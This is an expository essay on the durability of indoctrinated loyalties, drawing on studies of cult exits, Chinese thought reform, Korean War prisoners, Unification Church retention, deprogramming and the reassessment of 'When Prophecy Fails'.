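# Durability of Instilled Allegiances in Indoctrination, Cult Exit and Defection

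## What it means for an instilled allegiance to last or break

An instilled allegiance is loyalty to a group, cause or person that someone else deliberately produced by teaching, training or pressure. Schools, political parties, religious movements, armies and intelligence services all try to produce it. Some use indoctrination, which is teaching meant to make beliefs or loyalties resist later questioning. The methods range from a childhood of daily religious study to a residential workshop for strangers. To learn how long such allegiances last and what ends them, sociologists of religion interview people who left new religious movements, criminologists study gang members, and psychologists and political scientists talk to former terrorists. The answers depend on what counts as an ending.

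### Belief, felt loyalty and conduct

An allegiance can consist of belief (that the group's doctrine is true or its cause right), felt loyalty (attachment to the group and a sense of owing it something) and conduct (attending, paying, obeying, keeping its secrets, fighting for it). These go together in a contented member, but a member under strain may lose one and keep another.

Fader (2020), in *Hidden Heretics*, follows Yisroel, a Hasidic man from Brooklyn. At thirteen he noticed contradictions in the religious texts he was studying, and at twenty-nine he began reading forbidden scholarship online, hoping to resolve them. He came to doubt that God had revealed the Torah at Mount Sinai, the central premise of religious authority in his community. He kept observing the commandments, and first broke one in 2012, about nine years after he began reading online, when he switched on a musical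 mobile on the Sabbath to calm his crying daughter. After his wife found out, he promised her he would keep practising in front of the children. He had lost his belief but still practised in public. His loyalties are harder to classify. Love and duty tied him to his wife and children, fear of being cast out also kept him in the community, and he still wished that someone could give him his faith back.

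People can also feel loyal to a group without accepting its creed. For *Preachers who are not Believers*, Dennett and LaScola (2010) interviewed five serving Protestant pastors whose beliefs differed from what their congregations assumed. One of them, a 72-year-old campus minister called Rick in the paper, had not accepted conventional doctrine even as a student. He entered seminary partly to avoid the draft and partly because he would not leave the church that had formed him until he had argued with its best scholars. Decades later he still identified strongly as a Christian, which he explained in terms of belonging, saying "These are my people."

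Sue, by contrast, was still, in her own words, "101%" a Witness when the leadership expelled her. She is one of six former Jehovah's Witnesses whom Ransom, Monk and Heim (2021) interviewed in *Grieving the Living*. The expulsion came a few days after her wedding, because her husband's earlier divorce did not meet the group's scriptural rules and the marriage therefore counted as adultery. She won reinstatement and resigned only later, when she no longer believed the doctrine. It would therefore be a mistake to record her expulsion as a broken allegiance.

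Psychologists who study employees make a related distinction between reasons for staying in an organisation, which *Turning away from terrorism* (Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan) applies to terrorist groups. Affective commitment is emotional attachment to the organisation, normative commitment is a sense of obligation to it, and continuance commitment is staying because of what one would lose by leaving. The first two are forms of felt loyalty, but the third can keep a person in a group without any loyalty, and an observer who sees only conduct cannot tell the difference. A claim that an event broke an allegiance is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether belief, loyalty or conduct changed.

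### The words for leaving

Disengagement means ceasing to take part in a group, while deradicalisation means giving up its extremist beliefs. Windisch, Simi and colleagues, in *Disengagement from Ideologically-Based and Violent Organizations*, describe the first as a change in behaviour and the second as a change in belief, and hold that either can happen without the other. Someone may stop going to far-right rallies but still condemn "race-mixing", or may keep attending meetings and displaying the symbols after his commitment to the ideas has changed.

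Their formal definition of disengagement is less clear-cut than the contrast. They take it from Ebaugh's *Becoming an Ex*, a 1988 study of how people leave major social roles, in which a person disengages when he no longer accepts the rights and obligations that go with a role. That describes an attitude at least as much as a behaviour, and Sue would not have met it on the day of her expulsion. Altier and colleagues define disengagement as the process of ceasing terrorist activity, which is close to the plain behavioural version and easier to apply across cases. They also caution that some people take part in terrorism without holding radical views, and so have nothing to be deradicalised from.

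Deconversion is giving up a religious or political faith, usually together with its community. Streib (2012), in *Deconversion*, identifies it by five characteristics: the loss of particular religious experiences, intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering and disaffiliation from the community. Using these characteristics keeps researchers from equating deconversion with cancelled membership. A person can withdraw completely while still on the membership roll, and some religions, such as Islam, have no formal membership to cancel. Streib also sorts exits by where they lead. A secularizing exit ends belief and practice altogether. An oppositional exit leads into a religious organisation in greater tension with the surrounding society, such as a fundamentalist group, so a more demanding allegiance replaces the old one. In a privatizing exit, the person leaves the organisation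 but continues to believe and practise privately. Streib counts this as deconversion, but in the terms above it is disengagement with the belief intact.

Defection is leaving or betraying one's own side, often for its opponent. A soldier who crosses the lines has defected, and so has an intelligence officer who stays in his job but passes files to a rival service. Cult researchers use the word more loosely. Altier and colleagues note that in work on new religious movements "defection", "deconversion" and "disaffiliation" all refer to the same process of leaving, so a "defector" in that literature is usually just someone who left.

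Exits also differ in who decides on them. The Peace Science Digest, summarising a statistical study of people who left terrorist organisations, separates voluntary from involuntary departures, and individual departures from those in which a whole organisation turns away from terrorism. In practice, voluntary and involuntary departures can be hard to separate. Ransom and colleagues describe three ways of leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses: elders can "disfellowship" a member for breaking the moral code, a member can "disassociate" by resigning, usually in writing, or a member can "fade" by quietly ceasing to attend and preach. But elders may also treat someone who celebrates Christmas as having disassociated by conduct. Sue's resignation was only partly voluntary. She had begun to attend another church, the elders were moving to expel her again, and she described her options as "either jump or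 be pushed".

### Pushes, pulls and the stages of an exit

Most research on why people leave divides the causes into push factors inside the group, which drive a member out, and pull factors outside it, which draw a member away. The push factors listed by Altier and colleagues include unmet expectations, disillusionment with leaders and comrades, the strain of living in secret, burnout and loss of faith in the ideology. Their pull factors include marriage and children, a job or a course of study, friendships with moderates, money and amnesty. Windisch and colleagues stress that the two work together, so that an offer of steady employment, for example, would matter much less to a member who was not already short of income.

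The line between push and pull factors is not always clear. Windisch and colleagues class fear of prison as a push because it results from what the group does, even though the police and courts are outside the group. Altier and colleagues class amnesty, which removes the same fear, as a pull. They also acknowledge a larger weakness, which is that a list of factors does not explain why the same disappointment leads one member to leave and not another, how factors combine, or what a person goes through while leaving. Such a list also puts loss of faith, quarrels with comrades and exhaustion in the same category, although each would support a different explanation of what had kept the member in the group.

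Ebaugh tried to describe the way out. She had herself left life as a Catholic nun to marry and become a sociologist, and she drew on interviews with 185 people, among them ex-nuns, ex-doctors, ex-convicts, ex-alcoholics and divorced people. She found four common stages:

1. First doubts. The person begins to reinterpret what the role demands and what it costs. The feeling is often a vague dissatisfaction without a known cause, and it shows in cues that others may notice before he does.
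2. The search for alternatives. He compares other roles with his present one, and may rehearse one of them in advance. Friends, status or pension rights that he would lose weigh against going.
3. The turning point. Some event brings the dissatisfaction into focus and he decides, often with an outward act such as a letter of resignation. Many people then report a rootless interval, as if in mid-air.
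4. Life as an "ex". He has to build an identity that takes in the old role, and to deal with people who still see him in it.

Altier and colleagues find this description useful but reject its linear sequence. They write that no research has confirmed that people pass through the stages in that order, or that everyone passes through all of them. Doubt may change how a member behaves and therefore how others treat him, which adds to the doubt. Ebaugh warned that people looking back may describe an emotional decision as a rational one. Her model is also limited because she studied voluntary exits. In *Role exit from home to homeless*, Breese and Feltey applied it to women in emergency shelters and transitional housing, who had not chosen to leave their role, and had to put the steps in a different order. Expulsion from a religious group can also change the order, as it did for Sue, who began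 to doubt after her exit.

Everyone Ebaugh interviewed had also completed an exit. She acknowledged that some people never get past doubting and others doubt for years, but interviews with leavers cannot show how many.

### How to measure durability

Retention is the share of those who joined who are still members after a stated time. The monthly exit rate is the chance that someone who is a member at the start of a month has left by the end of it. If *h*₁ is the exit rate in the first month after joining, *h*₂ in the second, and so on, then retention after *n* months is

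*R*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

A hypothetical example shows why both measures are useful. One group loses 3% of its remaining recruits every month, while another loses 20% in each of the first three months and 0.3% a month after that. Both have 48% of their recruits left after two years, but after five years the first has 16% and the second has 43%.

A group's exit rate can fall over time because members' allegiance strengthens or because the least attached members leave first. Suppose half of recruits have a 15% chance of leaving in any month and the other half have a 1% chance. The group loses 8% of its members in the first month but only about 3% of those remaining in the thirteenth, because most of the loosely attached have left by then, even though no one's attachment has grown stronger.

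This arithmetic can't be done from a count of leavers alone. Two hundred former members with similar stories could be most of a movement that recruited 250 people, or 1% of one that recruited 20,000. Barker (2003), in *And the wisdom to know the difference?*, describes a design that avoids the problem. To test claims about the power of the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, she counted everyone who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979, more than a thousand people, whether or not they went on to join. It also matters who is counted at the start, because workshop guests, new recruits and children born to members are different populations, and an impressive figure for one may be a poor guide to the others. The survey of Americans that Ransom and colleagues cite measures retention among people who grew up as Jehovah's Witnesses, which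 leaves out adult converts, and the organisation publishes no figures on departures that would fill the gap.

Retention is also an incomplete measure because it records conduct rather than belief. It counts Yisroel as retained and Sue as lost on the day of her expulsion. Exit research tends to miss people like Yisroel by design. For example, a review of work on departures by Windisch and colleagues excluded fourteen studies of members whose beliefs had changed while they stayed active. Long membership is weak evidence of a durable allegiance if little has tested it. Ten years among people who all agree show less than one year with free access to critics, relatives and other work.

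### Four accounts of what holds an allegiance in place

On the first account, indoctrination remakes the mind. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, finds that those who explain cult membership this way generally follow Robert Lifton's 1961 book on thought reform and treat conversion as something done to the convert. The strong form of this account holds that the process is irresistible and irreversible, so argument, new friends and better offers should all fail to draw members away. Only a comparably forceful intervention should work, such as "deprogramming", in which relatives or hired agents seized members and held them until they renounced the faith.

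In another account, people stay because they believe the doctrine is true. Their allegiance should then break when they encounter new information, especially disconfirmation, an event that shows a belief or prediction to be false. They should also begin to doubt the doctrine before they leave.

The personal-ties account reverses that order. On this account, people stay because of the other members and find the doctrine plausible because those members believe it. The break should therefore begin with a change in relationships, such as a marriage outside the group, a friend's departure or a quarrel with a leader, and belief should fade after the ties have gone.

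Finally, allegiance may be an exchange. Members stay while the rewards of membership, minus its burdens, compare well with what they expected and with what they could have elsewhere, and while they have put too much into the group to walk away. On this view, allegiance should break when the group demands more, the rewards shrink or a better alternative appears, regardless of what the member believes.

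Few exits clearly favour one account over the others, because several conditions tend to change at once. When a man's brother leaves the movement, the man loses a tie inside it, hears criticism from someone he trusts and gains a place to stay outside, all in the same week. The accounts' predictions differ when one condition changes and the rest stay the same. A member who concludes that the doctrine is false but keeps his friends, income and standing should leave if belief was keeping him in, and stay if ties or a bargain were. A member who still believes after his whole family has left should stay if belief was keeping him in, and leave if his family was. If indoctrination remakes the mind, almost no members should reason their own way out of the doctrine.

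## The view that indoctrination remakes the person

The American journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English around 1950 as a translation of *hsi nao*, "wash brain", an expression his Chinese informants used for what the Communists did to people after taking power. The official name for the programme is usually translated as "thought reform", and the new government ran it in universities, offices, prisons and special "revolutionary colleges". Two books published in 1961 contain the best evidence of how it affected the people who went through it. Both treat thought reform as a serious means of changing people, but neither supports the claim that it was irresistible and irreversible.

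### The case from the Chinese prisons

For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton (1961) interviewed forty people in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He was an American psychiatrist who had already examined prisoners of war on their release from Korea. Twenty-five were Western civilians, about half of them missionaries, whom the Chinese authorities had imprisoned for one to five years, usually on flimsy or invented charges of espionage. The other fifteen were Chinese intellectuals who had gone through thought reform in universities or revolutionary colleges. Lifton met most of the Westerners within days of their release and typically spent fifteen to twenty hours with each.

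He describes the prison programme as confession, in which the prisoner exposed and renounced his past, combined with re-education, which was meant to make him a new man. He attributes its power to the joining of coercion with a moral appeal. Officials presented the process as medical treatment, and Mao Zedong had compared it to an operation for appendicitis.

The second book is *Coercive Persuasion*, by Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961). (Curtis Barker is not the Eileen Barker who studied the Unification Church.) Edgar Schein, an army psychologist, had also interviewed prisoners returning from Korea. He and his colleagues studied fifteen American civilians about three to five years after they had been through thought reform in Chinese prisons. They chose people who had felt its full force and had either changed or resisted, so their sample cannot show how often it worked.

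The strongest evidence for thought reform is what some of these prisoners said once they were free. When they reached Hong Kong, several Americans told the press they had been spies and had deserved their punishment, and one insisted, "We had no pressure put on us." Their captors could no longer punish them, so fear of the guards does not easily explain such statements. Schein and colleagues found no evidence that any of them had committed the crimes they had confessed to, and ample evidence that the prisons had been brutal. Charles Vincent, a French doctor who had spent three and a half years in prison, met Lifton five days after crossing the border. Before he would talk, he wanted to know whether Lifton was on the "people's side" or the "imperialists' side".

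From such interviews Lifton drew eight features of an environment that tries to remake people, and he offered them as criteria for judging any group. Chapter 22 of *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* names them as follows:

- Milieu control: the group controls what its members read, hear and tell one another, and eventually what they tell themselves. Lalich (2024), in *Thought-Reform System*, explains that a member then no longer struggles inwardly over what is true, and so spends no time on doubts.
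- Mystical manipulation: leaders plan events that look spontaneous, then present them as signs of a higher purpose.
- The demand for purity: everything is either good or evil, and members must keep striving for a perfection they cannot reach.
- The cult of confession: members must disclose faults, including imaginary ones, far beyond what law, religion or therapy would ask.
- The "sacred science": the doctrine counts as both morally ultimate and scientifically exact, so a person who questions it is both wicked and irrational.
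- Loading the language: stock phrases settle complicated matters before anyone can think about them. Prisoners learned to sort everyone into "the People" and "the Imperialists".
- Doctrine over person: when a member's own experience conflicts with the doctrine, he must reinterpret the experience.
- The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist, and outsiders who reject the truth have none.

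All eight features describe what a group does rather than what happens to its members, so a group could have all of them and still lose most of its recruits.

Schein's model deals with the change itself. He adapted it from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and it has three steps:

1. Unfreezing. Captors remove whatever keeps the prisoner's existing picture of himself stable. They cut him off from friends and letters, exhaust him, and put him among cellmates who denounce him. Guilt does much of the work, because he begins to feel that he must have done something wrong before he knows what it was.
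2. Changing. He finds a way out of this distress by adopting the outlook of people around him, often cellmates who are further along. He learns to judge his past by their standards, so that a conversation with a consul that he had thought harmless can become an act of espionage.
3. Refreezing. The new attitudes settle once they fit the rest of his personality and once the people who matter to him confirm them.

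The third step matters most for durability. If new attitudes need confirmation from the people around a person, a released prisoner loses that confirmation as soon as he crosses into Hong Kong. His family, church and newspapers then all support his old attitudes. Schein's sequence therefore gives no reason to expect a prison conversion to survive release, unless the person had rebuilt much of his personality around it or found new companions who supported it.

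### What became of the prisoners

The public fear of brainwashing came mainly from the Korean War, in which captured Americans made propaganda broadcasts and some confessed to germ warfare. The programme in the Korean camps was weaker than the one in Chinese prisons, and Lifton calls it an "export version". According to the Korean War Educator, a website on the war and its veterans, 4,418 American prisoners came home and 21, or about one in 211 of the survivors, refused to.

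Schein and colleagues explain that collaboration was common but conversion rare because the social control was effective and the indoctrination was "not very effective." The Chinese were skilled at breaking up the prisoners' social structure, and men who could no longer rely on one another collaborated, in most cases without any change of ideology.

Refusing to go home is also a poor measure of conversion. *The Hijacked War*, a history of the dispute over repatriation, reports that about two-thirds of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners in American-run camps went to Taiwan instead of returning to Communist China. Many of these men had been Nationalist soldiers before the Communists won the civil war, and had an older allegiance to go back to. Counting every refusal as a conversion would make the American-run camps look more than a hundred times as effective at indoctrination as the Chinese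 ones.

The Americans had mixed motives too. Twenty-three at first refused repatriation, but two changed their minds during a ninety-day waiting period and went to military prison when they returned. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, said he stayed because of racial discrimination in the United States. He had also lectured to other prisoners on communist theory and would probably have faced prosecution at home.

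The 21 who remained crossed into China in February 1954. Ten had moved back to the United States by the end of 1958, and fifteen by 1966. Adams took his family to Memphis that year, as the Cultural Revolution was making China hostile to foreigners. One of the others returned to his native Belgium. One settled in Czechoslovakia and one in Poland, each after marrying a woman from that country. Another died within months of arriving in China, and the movements of one more are unclear. Only James Veneris, who worked in a steel mill and became a dedicated communist, is known to have stayed in China for life.

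Even in this tiny group, most people eventually left China, though leaving did not always mean giving up communism. Richard Gordon went home in 1958 and reportedly continued to support it.

The civilian prisoners are a better test, since they went through the full programme and Lifton traced many of them three or four years later. He concluded that thought reform "must certainly be judged a failure" as a way of winning Westerners over to a communist view of the world. He counted one truly successful convert among the twenty-five, a Jesuit whom he calls Father Simon, and had heard of one or possibly two more among scores of other released prisoners. Most of the rest had become more hostile to communism than before their arrest. These prisoners left China because the authorities expelled them, so the group is not limited to people who had already rejected communist teaching.

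Lifton nevertheless thought that no one who had been through prison thought reform ever completely cast off its picture of the world and of himself. Father Vechten, a Dutch priest, was ashamed for years that he had made concessions without being physically tortured. Soon after coming home he bought a motorbike against everyone's advice, had a serious accident and spent two years in hospitals. A senior churchman reassured him there, and Vechten saw this as the turning point of his recovery. By then he hated communism more than before his arrest, because he thought it "opposed to humanity", but he still had a heightened sense of guilt. When a colleague blamed his table-tennis racket for a bad shot, Vechten told him that he ought to be put in prison in China to learn which faults were really his own.

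Mr Kallmann, a German merchant, had kept one of the methods. He held family meetings at which parents and children criticised themselves and one another, hoping to teach the children democracy. The children soon said they had too much homework to attend.

Feelings and habits had outlasted the doctrine in both men. These were sometimes painful, but they fell far short of loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. Some of these lasting effects were welcome. Lifton's Western subjects consistently said the ordeal had made them emotionally stronger and more sensitive to other people.

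Two things limit how far these results generalize. The Westerners had a settled adult identity and a home to return to, unlike children taught one creed from the start, as in Nazi schools. Most of the fifteen Chinese subjects had left the mainland, often because they reacted badly to thought reform, so they cannot show how well it worked on those who stayed. Schein and colleagues thought there was ample evidence that it had succeeded with parts of the Chinese population, but those people still lived under the government that had reformed them. This makes it hard to tell whether thought reform had remade them or they were responding to continuing pressure.

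Lifton (1968) recalled people from his Chinese interviews who had passed through a series of "identity fragments", each a combination of belief and emotional involvement that they could readily give up for another. If so, people who change quickly under indoctrination may change again just as quickly.

### Guests who could walk out

In the 1970s the argument turned to new religious movements in the West. Young people were leaving university to sell flowers for the Unification Church, and campaigners told parents that only irresistible and irreversible techniques could explain their behavior. Lifton's chapter on the eight features became a handbook for the dispute. In a 1989 preface, Lifton recalls hearing that deprogrammers used the chapter on recruits and that cult leaders were also studying it, apparently to distance their groups from the pattern.

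Brainwashing was supposed to take place at the residential workshop, so Eileen Barker tested the claim directly by counting how many of the London guests of 1979 joined. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that 90% of more than a thousand guests did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), her full account, gives slightly more detailed figures, with 8% joining for more than a week and fewer than 4% still members two years later. Even these guests had already shown more interest than most people. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, records 1,621 applicants for the workshops.

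An American study produced almost the same result, which helps answer the possible objection that the London workshops were mild. British members reportedly thought their American counterparts fanatical, and critics regarded the movement's camp at Boonville in California as the clearest case of brainwashing. The American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), followed 104 guests through a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and only 9% finally joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the movement than those who dropped out late, so existing ties affected the outcome as well as the workshops.

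High turnover also explains a disagreement about the movement's size. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, the chairman of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both statements could be true if most of those hundreds had since left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that converts were more likely to be counted than leavers, because the movement wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted to show that nobody could escape it without help.

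The British sociologist James Beckford found even faster losses. He estimated in 1985 that about 75% of British recruits left within a year of joining, and his informants blamed living conditions and treatment more than doctrine. If the chance of leaving is the same every month, call it *h*, then

(1 − *h*)¹² = 0.25, so *h* = 1 − 0.25^(1/12) ≈ 0.11

or about 11% a month. At that rate 6% of recruits would remain after two years and one in a thousand after five.

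Barker's figures imply a slower loss. If 8% of guests joined for more than a week and just under 4% remained two years later, nearly half of those joiners lasted two years, a loss of about 3% a month. Beckford and Barker may have started counting at different points. A recruit who leaves after three days lowers retention if the count begins on the day of joining, but is not counted if it begins after a week.

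As noted earlier, a group's monthly exit rate can fall simply because the least attached leave first, and that probably happened here. Suppose that four recruits in five have an 18% chance of leaving in any month and the fifth has a 1% chance. These made-up rates also leave 25% after a year, as Beckford estimated, but the later course is very different:

| | Constant 11% a month | Uncommitted majority, committed minority |
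|---|---|---|
| Exit rate in month 1 | 11% | 15% |
| Exit rate in month 13 | 11% | 6% |
| Remaining after 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Remaining after 2 years | 6% | 16% |
| Remaining after 5 years | 0.1% | 11% |

In the second case, almost everyone who remains after two years belongs to the committed minority. An observer visiting then might credit the indoctrination with their loyalty, although they were just as committed when they joined.

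### The committed core

One reply from defenders of the mind-control model is that 4% is a lot. They point out that only about 1% of those who attend Billy Graham's evangelistic crusades respond to the call to come forward, and that those people then go home to their jobs and families, whereas Barker's 4% were still in a demanding movement after two years. This is a fair point about the strength of the movement's appeal. But the two percentages have different starting populations, since a crusade fills a stadium with the merely curious and the workshop guests had agreed to stay at a residential centre.

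Another reply is that mind control is like a fishing net, which is defined by its structure even though most fish may swim through it. This saves the concept but makes it much less informative. If mind control consists only of certain conditions, such as Lifton's eight, then finding those conditions in a group doesn't show how long its members' allegiance will last. That still has to be measured by counting who stays and who leaves.

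The more serious reply, which the sociologist Stephen Kent has argued, is that brainwashing is useful for keeping members, not for obtaining them. His colleague Benjamin Zablocki built a research programme around what members lose by leaving. On this version, high turnover among newcomers is irrelevant, because the process works on people who have already stayed. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says that scholars have widely discredited the term "brainwashing", but accepts its occasional use as a metaphor for the social process that deepens commitment in a group's core. Defenders can also point to the most extreme cases, such as Jonestown in Guyana, where 918 people died in November 1978 in a mass suicide and murder ordered by their leader.

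Jonestown shows that a leader who controls an isolated settlement can obtain terrible obedience. It cannot show how long his followers' allegiance would have lasted elsewhere, since nearly all of them died there. Groups whose members survive provide some evidence. Barker reports that a large majority of the first cohort born into the Unification Church have left it. They had been in the movement since birth, so their leaving cannot be explained by indoctrination not yet having reached them.

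Adult converts who stay for many years are harder to interpret. CREST describes a typical career in which a convert may gain a spouse, children and a home inside such a group while losing old friends outside it, and so has more to lose by leaving as time passes. Low turnover among long-standing members would therefore be expected whether indoctrination had remade them or they stayed because of belief, family or reluctance to abandon what they had already put into the group. To support the remade-mind account in particular, these members would have to stay even after those other reasons had gone, and counts of remaining members can't show that.

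People in Barker's sample could leave the workshop, unlike prisoners in Beijing, so their turnover is also weak evidence about people held by force. Lifton followed up his prisoners after their release and found one lasting convert in twenty-five. Force kept people under pressure long enough to produce confessions and, in some, sincere conviction. For most of those who were convinced, the conviction did not last long after the pressure stopped.

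### Deprogramming

The reasoning behind deprogramming was that if a cult had replaced a person's mind, relatives might feel entitled to use force to restore it. Ted Patrick, an American whose son had become involved with the Children of God, began the practice in the early 1970s. Typically the parents of an adult member hired deprogrammers, who might hold the person captive for days or weeks. Patrick's methods included physical restraint and depriving people of food and sleep. Barker reports fees of tens of thousands of dollars or pounds, along with allegations of violence and, in some cases, rape. Deprogrammers were attempting much of what they accused the cults of doing, and CREST describes the practice as an enforced programme of "thought-reform".

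Deprogramming sometimes worked. Hassan, in *Robert Jay Lifton’s Eight Criteria of Thought Reform (Brainwashing, Mind Control)*, recalls that Lifton's book was instrumental in his deprogramming from the Unification Church in 1976, and he later became a prominent writer on cults. When deprogramming failed, according to Barker, people often went back to their movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. She considered much of this suffering unnecessary, since members were more likely than not to leave of their own free will.

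That base rate also makes the successes of deprogramming hard to assess. Beckford estimated that three-quarters of new recruits would leave within a year without intervention. A deprogrammer who seized recruits at random soon after they joined, and had no effect on whether they left, could still report a year later that 75% were out of the cult. Long-standing members would be much less likely to leave unaided, so a success rate means little without knowing how long each person had belonged and how many similar members left on their own. Former members' later accounts are also uncertain evidence. Critics noted that many of the most alarming accounts of mind control came from people who had been deprogrammed, and who may have learned to describe their experience that way during the deprogramming.

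Deprogramming eventually became legally risky. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR (Family, Action, Information, Rescue), a British anti-cult group, of kidnapping a 32-year-old Scientologist and causing bodily harm. In the United States, Jason Scott, an eighteen-year-old Pentecostal, underwent an unsuccessful deprogramming in 1991 after his mother sought help. A criminal jury acquitted the deprogrammer, Rick Ross, of unlawful imprisonment, but in 1995 a civil jury awarded Scott millions of dollars against Ross, two associates and the Cult Awareness Network, whose contact had referred Scott's mother to Ross. Ross later settled for $5,000 and 200 hours of his professional services, and the network dissolved in 1996. By 2011, Barker wrote, involuntary deprogramming had become rare in the West, although it continued in Japan.

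When deprogramming did change someone's mind, it took only a few days or weeks, which gives little support to the idea that indoctrination remakes a person permanently. It also doesn't show what had kept the person loyal. Someone locked in a room with his parents and a deprogrammer loses contact with every fellow member, hears criticisms of the doctrine that the group had kept from him, and learns that his family badly wants him back. Any of these might have changed his mind even if he had not been confined.

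## The view that allegiance rests on belief and breaks with new information

On this view, people stay in a group because they think its doctrine is true. They act sensibly on what they believe and will change course once they have better information. Deprogrammers held members in locked rooms and presented them with, among other things, criticisms of the doctrine that they had often never heard. If the view is right, those criticisms should have been enough without confinement.

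Many groups and governments act as if they accepted this view. Milieu control, the first feature on Lifton's list, is largely control of information, and states that jam foreign radio or block foreign websites presumably think their citizens' loyalty depends on doing so. Censorship is evidence that leaders fear losing loyalty, but they might not lose it if they stopped censoring.

A failed prophecy ought to be a good test, since the contrary evidence arrives on a known date and no leader can hide it. It is less decisive than it looks, because a prediction rarely follows from a doctrine alone. It follows from the doctrine (*D*) together with some further assumption (*A*), for example that the leader worked out the date correctly:

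If *D* and *A* are both true, then the predicted event happens.

When the event doesn't happen, at least one of *D* and *A* must be false, but logic doesn't determine which. A believer can therefore rationally give up the date and keep the doctrine. Carefully stated, the belief account predicts that a failed prophecy will damage the prediction itself more than the wider outlook behind it, and that the failure will not strengthen belief.

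### Dorothy Martin's flood

The best-known study of a failed prophecy, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), reported exactly that. In it, the American psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago. Martin believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. The messages foretold a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue believers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former missionaries. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

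On 20 December the group gathered at Martin's house to wait, but neither the saucer nor the flood came. Early the next morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that humanity had won a reprieve. According to the psychologists, members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves, and most of the committed members believed as strongly as before or more so.

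Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict. "I gave up my job because the flood was coming" conflicts with "there was no flood". People try to reduce the discomfort by changing one of the thoughts or by adding another that reconciles them, as the message about the reprieve did. Recruiting also reduces the discomfort, because every new believer makes the belief seem more likely to be true.

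The psychologists expected this only under five conditions. The believer had to be deeply convinced, to have done something for the belief that was hard to undo, and to have the support of fellow believers. The belief had to be specific enough for events to refute it, and the refutation had to be undeniable. If the psychologists were right, contrary evidence would strengthen the allegiance of a group's most committed members, the opposite of what the belief account predicts. They suggested that the idea could also explain the missionary zeal of the first Christians after the crucifixion.

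### What the observers' notes show

The political scientist Thomas Kelly compared *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of research notes, and with UFO magazines of the period. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) concludes that the group had been recruiting all along, that it soon dropped the prophecy, and that the observers had helped to produce the behaviour they reported.

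The argument that recruiting increased depended on the group having done little of it before December. But in April 1954 Martin had already received messages telling her to spread the news. That summer, Charles Laughead sent letters about the flood to editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently no recipient had published the first letter, but *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September. The letter announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. The psychologists' own notes also describe Laughead and others trying hard to persuade five visiting boys before the flood date, telling them that only 144,000 people would be saved.

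The book also treats similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman who came to the house. The psychologists presented this as part of a period of minimal recruiting. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the psychologists cited this to show how much energy the group was now putting into winning converts.

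The evidence that the researchers interfered with the group is more damaging. Martin's followers thought Riecken was spiritually important, called him "Brother Henry", and waited for him to bring them messages. He wrote in early December that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had had a message to bring. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, told the Laugheads an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and later pretended to receive extraterrestrial messages by automatic writing. Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the membership, so much of the "social support" on which the theory depended came from the people testing it.

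Riecken's part in the events of the night itself went as follows:

1. After the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, and mocked the first message in which Martin tried to explain it.
2. He left the house, and Charles Laughead followed. Riecken told him that he was struggling with doubt and asked for help.
3. Laughead answered with a long speech about keeping faith. He had cut himself off from his former life, he said, and "I can't afford to doubt."
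4. Riecken went back in, apparently ecstatic, and announced that his doubts were gone.
5. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and began to write. The result was the message about the reprieve.

Laughead's speech is the most striking statement of persistent belief in the case, and he made it to comfort a psychologist who was pretending to waver. Even taken at face value, it only weakly supports the belief account or Festinger's, because a man who says he cannot afford to doubt is describing his commitment as a bargain, in terms of what he has given up.

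### What became of the belief

In 1955, the year before the book appeared, Martin told the editor of the *Saucerian*, a UFO magazine, that she hadn't really expected spacemen to pick her up physically. Charles Laughead thought that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper that no one could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later took the name Sister Thedra and taught new students in California and the American Southwest for many years. They compiled twenty-four volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the flood prophecy or the message about the reprieve. Some of her students wrote that they understood very little of what had happened in those years.

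Kelly calls this a recantation. The Debrief's writer reasonably finds that too simple, because "our spirits were lifted" is also a way of saving the prophecy by giving it a new meaning. The record is strong evidence that nobody kept promoting the prophecy for long, but weaker evidence that Martin ever thought she had been wrong. Kelly found no formal recantation by either of the Laugheads.

The break-up of the group is hard to interpret too. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, while the Laugheads faced accusations of insanity and a legal dispute over their children. Festinger and his colleagues blamed these troubles for the end of the movement. Kelly points out that local flying-saucer groups rarely lasted long, some only a few months. He takes this to mean that dissonance did nothing to save Martin's group. It also means the group might well have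 dissolved in 1955 even if she had never named a date.

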